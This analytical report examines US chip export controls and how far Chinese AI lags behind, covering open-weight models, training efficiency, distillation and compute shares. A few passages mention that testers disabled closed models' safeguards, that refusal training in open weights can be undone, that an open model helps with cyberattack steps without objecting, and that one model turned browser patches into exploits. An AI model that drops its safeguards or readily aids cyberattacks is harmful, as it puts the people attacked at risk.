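AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, it was still well short of matching them (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.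 On a separate test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. Those models would refuse many such requests from an ordinary customer, whereas Kimi K3 helped with all of this without objecting. An attacker might therefore get more from the weaker model.

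Later estimates of the lag range from two to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The engineer Sebastian Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an older index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, on that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. By 3 December the same comparison gave a lag of 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could reach nine months.

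The longer estimates are probably nearer the truth for difficult work. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that such tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They don't think this was true of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

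### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper because chips do more calculation per dollar and better methods need less calculation for the same result. Researchers call the second improvement algorithmic efficiency. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

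Pilz and colleagues describe two effects, adapted from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that developers can get higher performance from the same budget over time, including those with the largest budgets.

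Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and better methods halve the compute needed for any result every eight months. The smaller developer can match the larger one's present model in about 27 months. By then the larger one can train a model that would take 1,000 units with today's methods, even if it buys no more chips.

It therefore gets harder every year for a government to deny a rival a fixed capability, such as a model that can design a particular weapon. Staying ahead of the rival need not get harder, unless performance on the task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute can hardly do better.

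Nobody knows precisely how fast methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times in January 2025. Under the paper's range, the smaller developer in the example would wait between 17 and 47 months.

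According to Epoch's figures, DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after the first GPT-4 and scored higher with less than a sixth of the training compute. As a rough estimate, this implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Companies claim larger gains. Moonshot says it raised computing efficiency by 250 per cent for Kimi K3, according to Xinhua, but that figure can't be converted to a yearly rate without a stated starting point.

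Small developers with few chips may benefit less than these averages suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured gain comes from methods that help mainly in very large training runs.

### What DeepSeek spent

People who think efficiency defeats the chip controls usually point to DeepSeek. In its technical report on V3, the company put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek noted, earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later reported a cost of only $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, but it built R1 on V3.

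SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million published for V3. Both figures can be right, because the smaller one covers only the final training run. A rival that already knew the method might repeat that run for the same amount, but DeepSeek needed far more hardware to find the method, test alternatives and serve its customers.

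Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the idea of chips as a lasting chokepoint is out of date, partly because DeepSeek's advances came from better memory management and synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips". DeepSeek showed that the controls couldn't stop a capable Chinese company from building a very good model cheaply. But V3 is a poor test of how a developer manages without good chips, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a version for China that calculated as fast as the best American chips of its day and differed only in having slower connections between chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American developers with far more compute could use them too. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips.

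### Learning from another model's answers

Better methods can't easily explain some recent results. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If methods halve the compute needed every eight months, that reduction should have taken 28 months. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to account for the whole difference.

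One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it gives similar ones. The strong model's developer has already paid to discover how to produce good answers, so the second developer avoids much of that work.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was distilling its models and disguising where the requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

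The three companies didn't immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. Tom's Hardware writes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation, but doesn't name them. In 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation by telling reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its training data from the web probably included some AI-written text. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and no one could tell from those records how much the copied answers improved any model.

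If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about one for every 460 that DeepSeek used to train V3. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, they would have cost $640,000. Distillation on this scale is much too small to replace the main training run, but it could be a cheap way to improve post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

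Post-training can make a large difference by itself. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes a statement from Z.ai that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". That doesn't mean Z.ai copied anyone. The newsletter Interconnects argues that people who focus on distillation overlook the market for practice tasks with automatic scoring. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new sets of these tasks, and companies a few months behind, often Chinese ones, buy the same sets later at a steep discount. For gains in coding, where a program can check whether an answer works, these purchases seem at least as plausible an explanation as distillation. American developers can do little to prevent the sales, because the sellers are other companies.

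Developers of closed models have more control over distillation, since the copier needs access to their models. They can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, leaving only the final answer to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that such measures could put open models about nine months behind, up from three to six. But the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect in November, so if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the rule caused it.

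### Withdrawing a model

Deleting a published model from a website doesn't disable the copies on other people's machines. AISI points out that the developer also can't watch for misuse, ban users or improve the safeguards, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai can no longer withdraw, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases that didn't yet have them, for about $1,000 each.

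A developer can still set terms for companies that have something to lose, though a criminal or a foreign army would presumably ignore them. Moonshot, for example, requires very large commercial operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro to reach a separate agreement with it. CafeF cites one report that puts the threshold at $20 million in yearly revenue.

Closed models are easier to withdraw, as the US government showed in 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreigners from its other users, so it disabled both models for everybody. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable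 returned to customers abroad on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), which relies on CNBC, confirms that an export restriction interrupted Anthropic's business for two weeks, after which Mythos returned only for selected agencies and companies. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) also reports that the US government had the two models withdrawn.

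The abandoned AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Epoch's estimates, that limit would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored higher. The June letter instead named particular models and restricted the use of a running service, so it didn't depend on how much compute anyone had used.

Washington could cut off Fable within days, but doing so gave customers abroad a reason to look at models it couldn't cut off. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. TechCentral.ie names several companies that already use Chinese open-weight models, including Coinbase and Shopify, but they chose them mainly to save money. There is little evidence yet of how many customers left because of the letter.

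Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models with encryption software, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. Encryption methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Model weights are similar in that they cost almost nothing to copy. But encryption ran on any office computer, while a company that wants to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro to a large number of customers has to obtain enough chips to run it.

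Users of open models also depend on the developer for the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict future Chinese releases, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A company may also decide to stop releasing its best models openly. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely copied in the world, has kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 private and offers the model only as an online service.

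## Whether the chip controls are holding

Chinese developers can combine older chips, Huawei's chips, rented chips and open-weight models, so the controls could withstand each substitute alone and still fail against all of them together. Critics of the controls think this is already happening, while supporters think the substitutes together help much less than they seem to.

### The case that the controls cannot hold

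The critics' argument has three premises:

1. Each substitute supplies much of what the best chips give.
2. Developers can combine the substitutes.
3. Restriction speeds up Chinese production.

If all three are true, the United States gains a short advantage at most and may lose its Chinese customers for good.

Tencent is a popular example of a company managing with weaker chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, which it could buy legally at the time, and argues that better software and modelling techniques have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States. But the H20 is an Nvidia chip, and the US government stopped its sale to China for several months in 2025. Tencent was therefore relying on a good substitute that US officials had allowed and could later withhold.

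*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip controls work only if officials can stop companies from renting equivalent compute or pooling weaker chips, and that the controls themselves give officials no means of doing either. The November rule on renting fills part of that gap, if the Commerce Department enforces it. Chatham House likewise expected in April 2026 that export controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling.

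In the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums argues that export restrictions speed up production in the target country. China had been trying to build a chip industry for years before the controls. A state fund set up in 2014 raised about $20 billion, and another $32 billion in 2019, but the results were poor because Chinese companies could buy better and cheaper chips abroad. The controls took away that choice, so Huawei and others had to work with Chinese suppliers and help them improve. Baums also criticizes policymakers for adopting the idea of a chokepoint without defining or testing it, and says people in the chip industry don't expect anyone's lead to last. He gives the example of Huawei, which replaced Qualcomm's chips in one of its phones, and says Qualcomm would lose 60 million sales in 2024 as a result. Phone chips are small, though,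 and SMIC has much more trouble making the large dies that AI chips need.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, calls the Biden administration's policy largely "a failure since day one" in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). ITIF supports keeping advanced technology from the Chinese military, but thinks that shutting American companies out of the whole Chinese market does more harm than good.

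### The case that the controls can hold

Supporters have three premises of their own:

1. A developer's capability, and the number of users it can serve, grow with its total compute.
2. Every substitute still needs chips somewhere.
3. The hardest stages of production stay concentrated.

David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that scale matters increasingly in AI development, because training larger models, running more experiments and serving more people all take compute. Anthropic agrees, and thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close only by exploiting loopholes in the controls and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stopped both, it writes, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in the policy it recommends. Its argument also implies that the controls have so far produced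 a smaller lead.

The claim that every substitute needs chips is the hardest of the six premises to dispute. Smuggled and rented chips are mostly Nvidia's, and a company that downloads or copies a model still needs chips to run it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power only helps China run less efficient chips and can't replace the chips and memory it lacks.

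The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That seems exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in compute, so a thirteenfold increase would bring it to about half of Nvidia's present output. If Nvidia's output more than doubles by 2027, Huawei would need about a thirtyfold increase. SMIC and CXMT can't deliver that in a year, so the Council is still right that Huawei won't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027.

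Some Chinese chip designers also depended on foreign factories until recently. The November rule closed a route by which foundries and packaging companies could clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

Both sets of premises can be true. Chinese production can speed up while China falls further behind, if everyone else's production grows faster. The dispute is therefore mostly about quantities.

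### China's share of the world's AI compute

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5 to 15 per cent, mainly because they count different things. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an Epoch AI figure of roughly 15 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11 per cent from the same database by measuring electrical power, which raises China's share because Chinese-made chips use more power per operation. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI compute had ended up in China (including chips made there)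 and 72 per cent in the United States.

Smuggling could account for much of the difference. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The total was therefore about 20 million, and China's 5 per cent was about 1 million. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by then. Adding these raises China's share to about 6 to 13 per cent.

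ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also tried to include rented chips. In April 2026 one researcher added up every source of supply, while another worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models would need. Both arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, though ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems. If ChinaTalk's central estimate is right, all the substitutes together gave China little more than half as much compute as Google owned.

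Even so, Chinese production is growing fast. According to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by about 5 per cent, so other makers added more chips than Nvidia lost.

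That is good evidence for the critics' claim about production, but it doesn't account for how powerful the chips are. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. For China to keep pace, the average chip sold there would have to be about twice as powerful as a year earlier, but Huawei's new 950 is weaker than the 910C. China's share of new computing power is therefore probably falling even as its factories expand, unless smuggled or rented chips make up the difference.

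The largest training runs also require the chips to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

China is much closer to the US in model performance than in compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in the spring of 2026 and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI may have a political agenda and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap.

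Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, says the gap has "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. But a small percentage difference can represent a lot of progress. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored only 1.3 per cent below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later. Measures in months are easier to interpret, although they depend on release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back finished models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

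A large shortage of compute can produce a lag of only months because the leaders' position moves so fast. If two developers progress at the same rate, then

lag in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth)

If a developer's hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world sales, and better methods make each chip 2.8 times as productive each year, its effective compute grows sevenfold a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. At that growth rate, the gap amounts to a lag of 17 months. The institute's own method gives 13 months, and the institute thinks distillation closes about half of that, which would leave a lag close to the one Epoch measures.

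At the same growth rate, doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by only about four months, and halving it would add about four. Even a sixteenfold shortage would produce a lag of little more than a year, so critics can't infer from a seven-month gap that the controls have failed. Supporters also can't expect a moderate tightening to put China years behind.

### Shortages at home and data centres abroad

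Chinese companies have complained about chip shortages for years. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the hardware to meet demand. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, warned that shortages could slow AI adoption. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had delayed releases because it lacked advanced chips.

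In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen called the new rental rule and American defences against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, said the restrictions had hardly affected firms like his, because few companies that build applications train their own models. The shortage is therefore most severe for the companies the controls are meant to slow.

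Up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been idle in early 2025, according to media reports that AI Frontiers cites. AI Frontiers partly blames state-owned companies that ran their data centres badly. Those idle chips don't help DeepSeek, but they suggest that China could get more out of the chips it already has without importing more.

The controls have had a clearer effect outside China. In July 2025 AI Frontiers could find only one announced plan to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, a deal for 3,000 in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government retracted. Data centres outside China ran overwhelmingly on Western chips. Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese hardware, because they also run on Nvidia's chips.

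### The missing comparison

To measure the controls' effect, we would have to compare Chinese AI with what it would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Epoch's data on the gap between American and Chinese models begins in 2023, after the controls of October 2022, so it has no earlier period for comparison. A steady gap of seven months could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they stopped China from catching up.

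According to AI Frontiers, the chipmaker SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government hadn't blocked the sale, and would probably have bought many more. It would then have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, in AI Frontiers' view. SMIC would certainly have done better with the machines, but second place is a guess, since Intel and Samsung also have EUV machines and still trail TSMC.

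Limited capital could also explain part of the gap. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan said that both limited capital and export controls hold back Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. Stanford put private investment in American AI at $286 billion in 2025, Business Today reports. That is more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese total, though the Chinese total misses much state funding.

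A lack of money can't be the main problem for the largest companies. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in South-East Asia, according to ChinaTalk, and the Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. At $30,000 each, those chips would have cost about $34 billion. Beijing's own import limits also cause some of the shortage that people attribute to Washington.

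Some of the talent gap between Chinese and American laboratories may be an effect of the chip controls. Qian reports that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, but also that researchers are reluctant to join them because they would have less compute for experiments.

How much of the lag the controls explain depends on how much compute Chinese laboratories would have had without them, which is unknown. By the lag formula, the controls explain about four months of the lag if the laboratories would have had twice their present compute, and eight or nine months if they would have had four times as much. These are upper estimates if distillation lets the laboratories recover part of the loss. If Baums is right, the effect also changes over time, because Chinese chipmakers that grew under the controls could eventually supply compute that China would otherwise have lacked.

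### Lessons from CoCom

The United States tried something similar from 1949 to 1994. It worked with most of its NATO allies and Japan through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from CoCom's history: the list of restricted goods kept growing, the Soviet Union got many of them anyway, and the allies quarrelled over enforcement.

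The best-known leak was discovered in 1987, when American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union the advanced milling machinery used to make the propellers.

CoCom may still have slowed the Soviet Union down. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and soon afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Its effect is hard to measure because the Soviet economy was so bad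 at developing civilian technology and spreading what it obtained.

China differs from the Soviet Union in this respect. Chinese companies learn from foreign technology and improve on it, so a leak is likely to help them more. China is also a large customer of America's allies, who see it as less of a threat than they saw the Soviet Union. Both differences make the present controls harder to sustain.

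Two differences from CoCom make the chip controls easier to enforce. CoCom had to cover computers, telecommunications, metalworking machines and power equipment, whereas a handful of companies supply the EUV machines, memory and fabrication that AI chips need. Also, the milling machines sold to the Soviet Union in breach of CoCom rules could make propellers for many years, but a smuggled AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear, so China needs a continuing supply.

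As predicted, the list has already grown, with Washington adding memory and rented compute to its 2022 rules. Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Each addition closes off a substitute, so growth doesn't by itself show that the controls are failing, but it does give more governments and companies a reason to resist.

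### How the controls perform against each aim

If the controls aim to deny China capable AI, they have failed. Anyone in China, including the armed forces, can use models about as good as America's best of seven or eight months earlier. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. The controls have done better at limiting scale. No Chinese company can match the largest American data centres or serve as many users with the most demanding models.

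The evidence is strongest that the controls have delayed China. China is short of chips, the compute gap is large, and the gap between American and Chinese models has lasted since 2023. The controls probably account for several months of the gap between models, but we can't give a precise figure without a comparison case. One supporter quoted by The Cipher Brief says that despite smuggling the controls impose "a large differential cost" on China, which fits this evidence.

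Whether the gap will last is much less certain. Epoch AI expects Huawei's disadvantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together these make a roughly hundredfold difference, so Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's. The compute gap should therefore last until 2028, unless China buys foreign chips or memory in large quantities. The gap between models could still close if Chinese developers keep distilling American models, which means training their own on the American models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects attackers to find ways round them.

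The controls have given Washington little leverage over Beijing. China turned away most of the H200s it was offered and responded to other American restrictions with rare-earth controls. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* warn that it may retaliate against the November rule too. Washington has more leverage over third countries, since nobody else can supply them with advanced chips in quantity, and over individual Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

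### Signs to look for by the end of 2028

DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's chips, and Alibaba says it is training the next Qwen models on its own chips. These models may be the most informative test of the controls. If they do well, it will be hard to argue that China still needs Nvidia for training.

| What to watch | Result that would favour supporters | Result that would favour critics |
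|---|---|---|
| Models trained on Chinese chips | Long delays, or a return to Nvidia | A lag of seven months or less |
| Average lag on Epoch's index | More than nine months | Less than four months |
| Huawei's shortfall in usable memory in 2028 | Well above 11-fold | Well below 11-fold |
| Horinger data centre in early 2028 | No more than the 141,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch projects | Far more, or several Chinese sites of that size |
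| Rented compute after existing services' 90 days end in February 2027 | A large fall that other sources don't replace | Little change, or a move to shell companies and data centres in the United States |
| Chinese AI chips abroad | Still only small installations | Large data centres in South-East Asia or the Middle East |
| China's own EUV machines | No working chips by the end of 2028 | Working chips, with production to follow |
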